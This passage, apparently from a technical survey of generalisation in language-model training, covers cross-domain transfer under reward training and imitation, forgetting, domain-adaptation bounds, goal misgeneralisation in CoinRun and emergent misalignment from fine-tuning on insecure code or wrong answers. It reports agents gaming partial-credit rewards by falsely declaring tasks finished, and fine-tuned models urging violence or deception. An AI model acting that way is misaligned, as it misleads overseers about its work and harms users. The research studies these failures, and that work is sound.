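Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker. Training on checked answers more than doubled the conversation score, but left it 15 points below the score from chat training. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended quality, the model scored 29.9 after training on checked answers and 61.2 after chat training. More checked questions didn't close the gap. Another group trained a model on 46 times as many, from many subjects, and it scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard. A checker gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a muddled one if both reach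 the right result, so it doesn't encourage good writing. A reward model does encourage it, but on mathematics prompts it helped conversation only slightly, probably because good answers to such questions differ so little.

The chat result is less surprising given that the chat prompts covered many subjects, not a single unrelated domain. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a good reward model may score correct reasoning higher, in which case chat training partly rewarded the same thing as mathematics training.

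### Why the experiments disagree

Any reward training can teach a base model a good deal, such as the habit of working through a problem and finishing with a clear answer. The distilled model that Hu and colleagues used had already learned this by imitation. Training it on mathematics raised its accuracy by 3.1 points on mathematics but lowered it by 1.8 on everything else. When they repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lacked that preparation, accuracy rose by 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on everything else.

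The difference between trained and untrained domains was about five points for both models, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that weak transfer is inherent in the method. But both of the Llama model's figures were a little over three points higher than the distilled model's, which may mean it received a general benefit that the distilled model already had. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

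The studies also disagree about what a domain is. Stojanovski and colleagues count algebra and geometry as separate domains, while Hu and colleagues would put both under mathematics. Yin and colleagues found a large gain in code after mathematics training, which is the same kind of transfer that Hu and colleagues found. None of the benchmarks in the table above tests law or medicine, and training on checked mathematics answers made no difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results therefore give little reason to expect better legal answers from mathematics training. Zhu and colleagues' student model trained on mathematics gained heavily on general knowledge, but it too started from a base model.

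Gains may also depend on how familiar the model already is with the tested domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved mainly when the training came from the same domain.

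Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and science, so the models had already learned those abilities. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining data. The unfamiliar domains also included some of the hardest tasks, and difficulty limits transfer even within a familiar domain. Training on other subjects helped much more with easy mathematics benchmarks than with AIME. Difficulty, rather than pretraining, could therefore explain part of the pattern.

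The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, the AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but HumanEval fell from 82.3 to 73.1. The drop came late, after about 100 training steps. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained domains grew during training before levelling off. General benefits seem to come early and specialisation later, so studies that stop at different points can reach different conclusions about the same model.

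Training on several domains avoids much of the trade-off. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six sets of problems, it did about as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

### Whether reward training only draws out existing abilities

A common interpretation of these results is that reward training mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. If so, training in one domain would help in another by making existing abilities easier to use, and the choice of training domain would matter little.

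Some gains are hard to explain as newly learned skill. Yin and colleagues repeated their chat training on a base model with 8 billion parameters, and its HumanEval score rose from 32.9 to 90.2. A few thousand chat requests can't teach a model to program. The untrained score was also well below the smaller base model's 58.5, so it probably reflected how the larger model responded to the questions more than how well it could program. For the smaller model, about 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4, and using five times as many added less than three points more.

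Cheng and colleagues describe work by Shao and colleagues in which random or even incorrect rewards substantially improved mathematics scores. Like a baseline, a reward decided by coin toss adds nothing to the expected gradient, so it can't teach the model which answers are right. Any consistent improvement must come from details of the training algorithm that happen to strengthen useful tendencies the model already had. Other groups obtained large gains by training on a single example, or by rewarding a model only for being more certain, whether or not its answers were correct.

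These effects are strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. Stojanovski and colleagues saw a similar difference with genuine rewards. Training on generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points and a Llama model's by 1.1. Almost any training seems to improve Qwen models at mathematics, so these gains are weak evidence for transfer. Most of the large positive results above come from Qwen models, although Yin and colleagues report the same pattern for a Llama model.

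Repeated sampling tests more directly whether reward training adds new abilities. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers call the average of this probability over a set of problems pass@k. If reward training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as $k$ grows.

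The original model can overtake the trained model when both get many attempts at each problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the chance of solving one from 30% to 90% but lowers the chance of solving the other from 3% to 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16.5% to 45%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 93% to 53%, because the original model usually solves the second problem at least once and the trained model rarely does. The chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts is called pass@$k$. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward training fails to improve pass@$k$ when $k$ is large, and concluded that the training adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

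Cheng and colleagues reproduced this on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose base model caught up at 64 attempts. But their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On zebra puzzles, where the solver must work out from a list of clues who lives in which house, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts. Such puzzles are probably much rarer in pretraining text than competition mathematics. Yin and colleagues' trained models also stayed ahead on AIME, but the comparison ended at 32 attempts.

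The test has some weaknesses. Reward training makes a model's answers less varied, and Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the lost pass@k by sampling more randomly. The test also counts lucky guesses as correct. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

A more basic difficulty is that a new ability can be a combination of old ones. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. By the sampling test, this is a new ability, yet the model could already do every step. Whether to call the change elicitation or learning is partly a matter of definition. Transfer depends on whether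 the more reliable steps or the habit of combining them is also useful in other domains.

### Recombining skills in agents

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) investigate this for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They distinguish skills, such as writing a correct search command, from behaviours that span several steps, such as checking a result before finishing. They hypothesise that pretraining and imitation supply the skills, while reward training mainly shapes the behaviours that select and combine them. Such behaviours would be useful in many domains.

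River, a method for training such agents, starts by removing faulty practice tasks. More than 60% of the tasks in an existing collection had at least one problem, such as a checking program that accepted wrong solutions. Training on the best 3,500 tasks, less than 30% of the collection, improved the starting models more than training on all of it, on average by 106% more on one benchmark and 30% more on another.

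To find out what reward training had changed, the researchers had another language model record which of 60 skills appeared in an agent's attempts at 589 tasks. Skills that had often occurred together before training still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. Training had a much larger effect on which tasks the agent solved with similar sets of skills, where the correlation was 0.27. A statistical model based on 12 behaviours ranked a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 74% of the time after reward training, up from 64% before. A model based on which skills appeared did so about 55% of the time, close to chance.

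This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. An agent's choice of commands varies between attempts, so the correlation of 0.27 needs to be compared with the correlation between two sets of attempts by the same unchanged agent. The record also shows only whether a skill appeared, not how well the agent used it, so it would not change if reward training made the agent better at writing search commands.

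Behaviours can also accompany success without causing it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded an agent for checking its work, it checked more often, but its scores did not improve. Penalising it for repeating commands did raise its scores.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence that reward training depends on existing skills. Researchers trained two copies of a model on 13,600 demonstrations each, using a narrow set for one copy and a set covering a wider range of skills for the other. The copies scored about the same at first, but after identical reward training the broadly trained copy scored much higher. We would expect this if reward training can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already.

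The experiments on transfer also fit the hypothesis. Yao and colleagues divided the practice tasks into eight domains and trained the agent on some of them. Training on only four domains didn't lower overall performance. Training on only two, debugging and system administration, lowered it, but the agent still improved in untrained domains such as data processing and numerical work.

These agents improved outside their training domains, while those of Liu and colleagues mostly got worse. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define a domain. Debugging and data processing both involve typing commands into a terminal, whereas a shop and a Sokoban grid have different commands, goals and descriptions. A habit such as abandoning a command that keeps failing carries over directly from one terminal task to another.

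A poor reward can make transfer worse even as training appears to succeed. In an earlier experiment, Yao and colleagues gave agents partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. An agent with narrow preparation learned to stop early and declare the task finished. Its scores rose on new tasks from the training source but fell on outside benchmarks. An agent with broader preparation improved on both, perhaps because it could solve enough tasks properly to need the shortcut less.

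### Why imitation disturbs other abilities more

Reward training on a narrow domain sometimes damages other abilities, but imitation usually does more damage. In the table above, training a model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered its GPQA score from 43.4 to 10.1. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25, so much of this loss must have come from the model failing to give usable answers.

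In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements by imitating 1,000 counterexamples. Its success rate at this rose only from 30% to 35%, while its success rate at recognising true theorems fell from 27% to zero. Every statement in training was false, so always offering a counterexample fitted the data perfectly, much as "always answer 0" fitted the strings that began with 0.

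Reward training also used only false statements, yet it undid the damage, raising success at finding counterexamples to 50% and recognition of true theorems to 65%. Recognition reached only 34% when the reward penalised giving up and gave partial credit for objects that met a statement's conditions without disproving it. That reward gave the model an incentive to propose a counterexample even when none existed.

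Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods more systematically. For imitation they used correct answers from a much larger model, and for reward training they used GRPO. After training on one task, they measured the average loss of accuracy on the others, along with further tests of mathematics and safety. These are the changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a negative loss is a small gain:

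| Training task | Gain from imitation | Loss elsewhere | Gain from GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A Qwen model showed the same pattern, though imitation caused smaller losses. A lower learning rate reduced the losses from imitation, but the model then learned less of the new task.

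Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves its probabilities on the new task, as measured by the KL divergence from the original policy. They first tested this on a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A simple curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had learned by imitation or from rewards. In language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less accurately.

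Why reward training should move a model less follows from a short calculation. Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy, and let $p$ be its chance of a correct answer. Sampling from $\pi_0$ and keeping only the correct answers gives the policy $q^*(y)=\pi_0(y)/p$. For any other policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p\,q^*(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\ln\frac1p.$$

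The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$, so $q^*$ is the perfect policy closest to the original model. It keeps the original model's relative probabilities among correct answers, and the KL-penalised optimum approaches $q^*$ as the penalty shrinks to zero.

In the earlier example, the base model gave the wrong answer A a probability of 0.70 and the right answers B and C probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05. The closest perfect policy gives B 0.83 and C 0.17, and its divergence from the base model is $\ln(1/0.30)\approx1.20$. A model that learns from a teacher who always demonstrates C also becomes perfect, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)\approx3.00$.

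Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reward training without a penalty converges to the closest perfect policy. Real reward training tends to exaggerate the original preference for B, but even a model that always gave B would have a divergence of only $\ln 4\approx1.39$. The theorem concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting in the measurements was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. In the digit experiment the two predicted forgetting almost equally well, with $R^2$ of 0.93 and 0.96 respectively.

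If this explanation is right, imitation should be harmless when the demonstrations keep the model close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the digit task by calculating the perfect set of labels closest to the starting model and training on those. The network forgot even less than it did with reward training. Imitating the output of a network that had finished reward training worked as well as the reward training. Reinforcing only the model's correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, so negative weights on wrong answers are not what preserves them.

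Chen and colleagues also conclude that training on the model's own current answers is what limits forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their experiments, so the penalty isn't the main reason GRPO causes little forgetting. But they find that divergence from the original model does not always predict forgetting, and one of their results is hard to explain if forgetting depends on that divergence. Models trained to imitate their own correct answers, all sampled before training began, forgot a great deal, even though the target of this training is exactly $q^*$, the closest perfect policy.

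A likely reason is that training on a fixed set of answers makes those particular wordings far more probable than the target $q^*$ does. New samples would limit this because they come from the current model. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. This explanation would reconcile the two accounts if the models that forgot had moved far from $\pi_0$, but the exceptions Chen and colleagues report suggest that divergence is only part of the explanation.

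A simple simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that reward training's advantage over imitation also depends on the model. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate bell curves, and trained a policy to cover the new one. When the policy was a single bell curve, the equivalent of reward training lost 70% of the old knowledge and the equivalent of imitation lost 64%. When the policy had two peaks, imitation lost 12% and reward training lost almost nothing, because it could move one peak and leave the other alone. Large language models probably resemble the second case, since they can behave very differently in response to different prompts.

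A model trained on its own answers can still lose other abilities. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained learned from their own attempts, yet got worse in most other environments. How the model acquired the older ability seems to matter. In one set of runs, it had learned to use the online shop in only 20 steps of reward training, and later training in another environment cut its success in the shop from 34% to 15%. In another set, it had first imitated demonstrations that included the shop, and later training elsewhere lowered its success there from 38% to between 31% and 36%. Liu and colleagues found that imitating demonstrations first protected the model's performance in the environments the demonstrations covered, but made it worse in those they left out.

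## What the training data leave undecided in new domains

The experiments in the previous section measured how training in one domain changed a model's performance in others. To predict these changes using the regression view, we need to know which function training will produce among those that fit the data equally well.

### Sorting by shape or by colour

Suppose a factory trains a network to sort objects by shape, and in the training data every cube is yellow and every ball is blue. "Sort by shape" and "sort by colour" give the same answer on every training example and on every held-out example from the same source, but opposite answers for a blue cube.

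A linear model shows what decides between them. Let $s$ be +1 for a cube and −1 for a ball, and let $c$ be +1 for yellow and −1 for blue. Colour enters the input multiplied by a number $k$, which is large if colour fills more of the picture than edges do. The model is

$$f=w_s\,s+w_c\,k\,c,$$

and a positive output means "cube". It fits the training data exactly whenever $w_s+k\,w_c=1$. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is $w_s=1/(1+k^2)$ and $w_c=k/(1+k^2)$. Its output for a blue cube is $(1-k^2)/(1+k^2)$.

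| Strength of colour in the input, $k$ | Training error | Output for a blue cube | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 | Ball (follows colour) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.8 | Cube (follows shape) |

The preference for small weights settles the choice in favour of whichever property the input shows more strongly, regardless of which one the factory intended. Adding one blue cube labelled "cube" to the training data would remove the ambiguity, because an exact fit would then require $w_c$ to be zero.

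### A guarantee for new domains, and when it is empty

The standard theorem on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $P$ be the training domain, $Q$ the new one, and $H$ the class of functions that training could choose from, each of which answers yes or no. For every function $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_P(h)+D+\lambda.$$

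Here $\varepsilon_P(h)$ and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ are the error rates of $h$ in the two domains. The divergence term $D$ is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often two functions in the class disagree:

$$D=\max_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_Q[h\ne h']-\Pr_P[h\ne h']\Big|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the error in $P$ plus the error in $Q$ of the single function that does best on both together.

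The proof compares $h$ with that best function, $h^*$. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher in $Q$ than in $P$. In $P$ they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most $\varepsilon_P(h)+\varepsilon_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

Now suppose the new domain contains only blue cubes and yellow balls. The shape rule and the colour rule never disagree in the factory and always disagree here, so $D=1$. The shape rule is right in both domains, so $\lambda=0$. The bound for either rule is therefore $0+1+0=1$, which guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound is exact for the colour rule, which gets every new object wrong, but it is the same for the shape rule, which gets every one right.

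The term $\lambda$ covers a different problem, where no single rule works well in both domains. Suppose a second factory uses the same objects but calls yellow cubes "balls" and blue balls "cubes". Any rule that labels an object correctly in one factory then mislabels it in the other, so every rule's two error rates sum to 1 and $\lambda=1$. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, and a small value doesn't show which rule that domain requires. In the example, $\lambda$ would be zero whether the new labels followed shape or colour.

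Engineers can estimate $D$ from unlabelled inputs alone. They train a classifier of a suitable form to tell the two domains apart, and $D$ is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. If the best such classifier mistakes 5% of each domain for the other, $D$ is 0.90. A few words are enough to distinguish a problem about integrals from a question about a tenant's deposit, so for a flexible class of functions $D$ will be close to 1. The estimate also has a sampling error, which grows with the capacity of the class. If the capacity and the number of unlabelled examples are both a million, the formula allows for an error of more than 20, although $D$ cannot exceed 1.

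Transfer can succeed even when the bound is too loose to be informative. Zhu and colleagues' student model improved greatly on general knowledge after training on mathematics, although those domains are also easy to tell apart. The theorem has to hold for the worst function in the class that fits the training data, whereas training returns one particular function, which may transfer better. Labelled examples from the new domain help directly. Ben-David and colleagues show that if training gives these examples a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the gap between the weighted error and the error in the new domain is at most $(1-\alpha)(D+\lambda)$.

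### Equally accurate networks that differ elsewhere

The no-free-lunch theorem counts every function that fits the data, including absurd ones that no network would learn. Real training leaves a smaller but more troublesome ambiguity, which D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification. As *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes it, many settings of a network's parameters reach the same low loss, but some of them solve the problem in different ways and so generalise differently. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model is an example, because its accurate predictions did not settle whether the network used a force law.

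A maze experiment closely resembles the factory example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the object through one particular colour channel, such as the green values of the pixels. Yellow contains green and red doesn't, so an agent that relied on green could find the yellow gem and miss the red line. The choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different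 random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance events) could change which object an agent preferred, so a preference for the gem doesn't show that networks prefer colour in general.

Shortcut learning is a related failure in supervised training, where a network relies on a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that has seen cows only in meadows may use the grass to recognise them and miss a cow on a beach. Underspecification makes shortcuts possible, but the two are different, because networks can behave differently under a distribution shift without any of them using an obvious shortcut, and every network from a training procedure may use the same shortcut.

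### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent that has learned a shortcut can look as if it is competently pursuing the wrong aim. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

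They called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from playing badly in new conditions. They defined it by behaviour, so the network need not contain a representation of a goal. Two parts of the trained agent seemed to follow different substitutes for the coin. The part that chose moves favoured going right, and the part that predicted future reward favoured the place where the coin used to be.

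Counting only the coins collected can make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the misplaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% just by bumping into it on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Small changes to the training levels fixed much of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area. A little variety in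 the right respect may be enough, but the amount needed depends on the task.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary reward training allows such failures when the revealing levels are rare. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is out of place in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible reward can return that agent. If the coin is out of place in 90% of levels in use, and the agent loses more than 0.5 each time it ignores the coin, its average reward falls short by more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The CoinRun agent did much better with 2% of coins out of place, so it still matters which behaviours the network tends to learn.

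Their remedy is to train on regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in that level. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the most regret. If an agent ignores the coin, the adversary chooses levels where the coin is away from the end, so these rare levels become common in training. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has no regret in any level, so an agent within 0.02 of the ideal on this objective is within 0.02 of the best reward on any mixture of levels. In their grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but did not eliminate it. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce and that carry a correct reward, so it would not cover the question about the deposit if the adversary were limited to mathematics problems.

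### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that contained a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code, as they intended, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which few researchers had expected. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The team called this emergent misalignment.

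The often-quoted rate of about 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 50% for the later model GPT-4.1. A model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

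Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including law, health, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, then wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 general prompts. They classed an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

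Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced a broadly misaligned model, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. The model trained on subtly wrong mathematics scored 71% for misalignment, compared with 20% for the one trained on insecure code and zero for the original model. Although learning to solve mathematics problems did little to improve answers to legal questions in earlier experiments, learning to get mathematics wrong changed this model's advice on almost everything. The training transferred a way of behaving that nobody had asked for, rather than an ability.

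Reward training had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned outside the training subject too. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training strengthened something already in the model.

### Why the harm spreads

The training data are ambiguous in the same way as the factory's. "Write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "give harmful answers" both fit every training example, but they imply different behaviour everywhere else. It is not yet settled why training should end up nearer the broad rule, or where that rule then applies.

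Wang and colleagues attribute the broader misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on wrong answers to personas the model learned from pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many directions, and looked for directions that became more active after this fine-tuning. The most influential one was active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made 57% of answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. After reward training, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

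Suppose a model is 99% likely to answer as a careful character, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 1% likely to answer as a malicious one, who writes it 90% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90, so after two examples its probability is about 99%. Strengthening that character lowers the training loss, but it also strengthens the character's views on money and humanity.

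OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other directions weaken during the fine-tuning, and that restoring some of them re-aligns the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) also attributes the misalignment to structure that exists before fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation closest to the regression view. They measured how far each of 822 prompts from real users lay, inside the original model, from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts nearer to the training data drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. We would expect this if fine-tuning works like kernel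 regression with a measure of similarity learned in pretraining.

The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. Rewriting the advice as code made the general questions less similar to the training data, and the misalignment fell sharply.

The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The correlation was calculated from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, and reported for the network layer that gave the best result. Both choices tend to raise a correlation. In the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Adding a random token to a prompt could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but the change in distance hardly predicted this. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts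 predicted it better.

Li and colleagues think their results refute the persona account. They told ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

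Their better argument is against the idea that misalignment is a single direction inside the network. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and for insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. So such models probably don't all share one "evil" direction. There could still be several personas, and Wang and colleagues had themselves found that different datasets activate different ones. Personas may explain what kind of harm a model does, and distance may explain where that harm spreads.

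Another proposal is that the broad rule is easier to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes this view to Soligo and colleagues, and itself argues that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support for Soligo and colleagues' proposal. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

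### How reliable the effect is

Follow-up studies in 2026 found that emergent misalignment is real but varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models, comparing a copy of each trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two models were consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

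The timing of misalignment during training is also relevant to the explanations. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps and was not yet significantly misaligned. If the broad rule were easier to learn in every sense, we might have expected it to appear first. Stopping early avoided measurable misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. But it may not always remove the cause, because an early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one when the researchers gave it adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues likewise found the toxic persona more active when only 5% of the data were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

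Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct. They left out test items from the training subject, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed. For the bad data, they measured how much of the possible increase in misconduct occurred:

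| Model | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size had no clear effect, contrary to Schreiber and Goldstein's result and to Wang and colleagues' finding that larger versions of GPT-4o were more susceptible. Differences in the data probably explain part of the disagreement. Insecure code was a weak cause of misalignment in Domingues and colleagues' eight open models too. Averaged over those models, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. One of their sets of wrong mathematics also produced none, but it noticeably increased deception, so testing with a few questions can fail to detect a change in behaviour.

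Some of the differences between models may have mundane causes. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method could adjust the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers.

Both the cause of emergent misalignment and how to reverse it remain uncertain. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with the same amount of good health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but attributes it largely to a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch back and forth between good and bad conduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which certain contexts could still trigger misconduct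 after three common remedies, though less often.

### Does simplicity explain only in hindsight?

A defender of the regression view can say that none of these cases is surprising in principle. The data were ambiguous, training tends to produce simpler functions, and a fuller account of that tendency would predict which function the network learns in each case. "Run right" is simpler than "find the coin", and "give harmful answers" is simpler than "give harmful answers about code and good ones about everything else".

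The objection to explaining generalisation by simplicity is that we learn which rule was simpler only by looking at the result. If fine-tuning on insecure code had affected only code, a defender of this explanation could have said that the simplest change to a model is the smallest one. In fact the effects spread beyond code, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites a pre-publication survey in which experts found this result highly unexpected.

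Ordinary ideas of simplicity are also poor predictors of what networks can learn. Gradient descent struggles with sparse parity, which has a one-line rule, yet networks predict the shapes of proteins well, even though no one has found a short rule for them. And if the same training leads maze agents to favour colour with one random seed and shape with another, ranking the two rules by simplicity can at most give the odds of each result.

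The charge is unfair to some versions of the defence. In the factory example, anyone who knows $k$ can calculate the answer for a blue cube before training begins, and the kernel theory allows the same kind of calculation for very wide networks. Li and colleagues' distances partly succeed in the same way, because they come from the model before fine-tuning. They predict which prompts will draw the worst answers, but not that harmfulness is what will spread from flawed code. A defence is an explanation if its measure is specified in advance, because it can then turn out to be wrong. Nobody yet has such a measure for predicting whether a large language model will learn a broad rule or a narrow one.

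Even a precise preference might not favour the rule that trainers want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with singular learning theory, in which each solution pays a cost of roughly

$$n\,\ell+c\,\ln n$$

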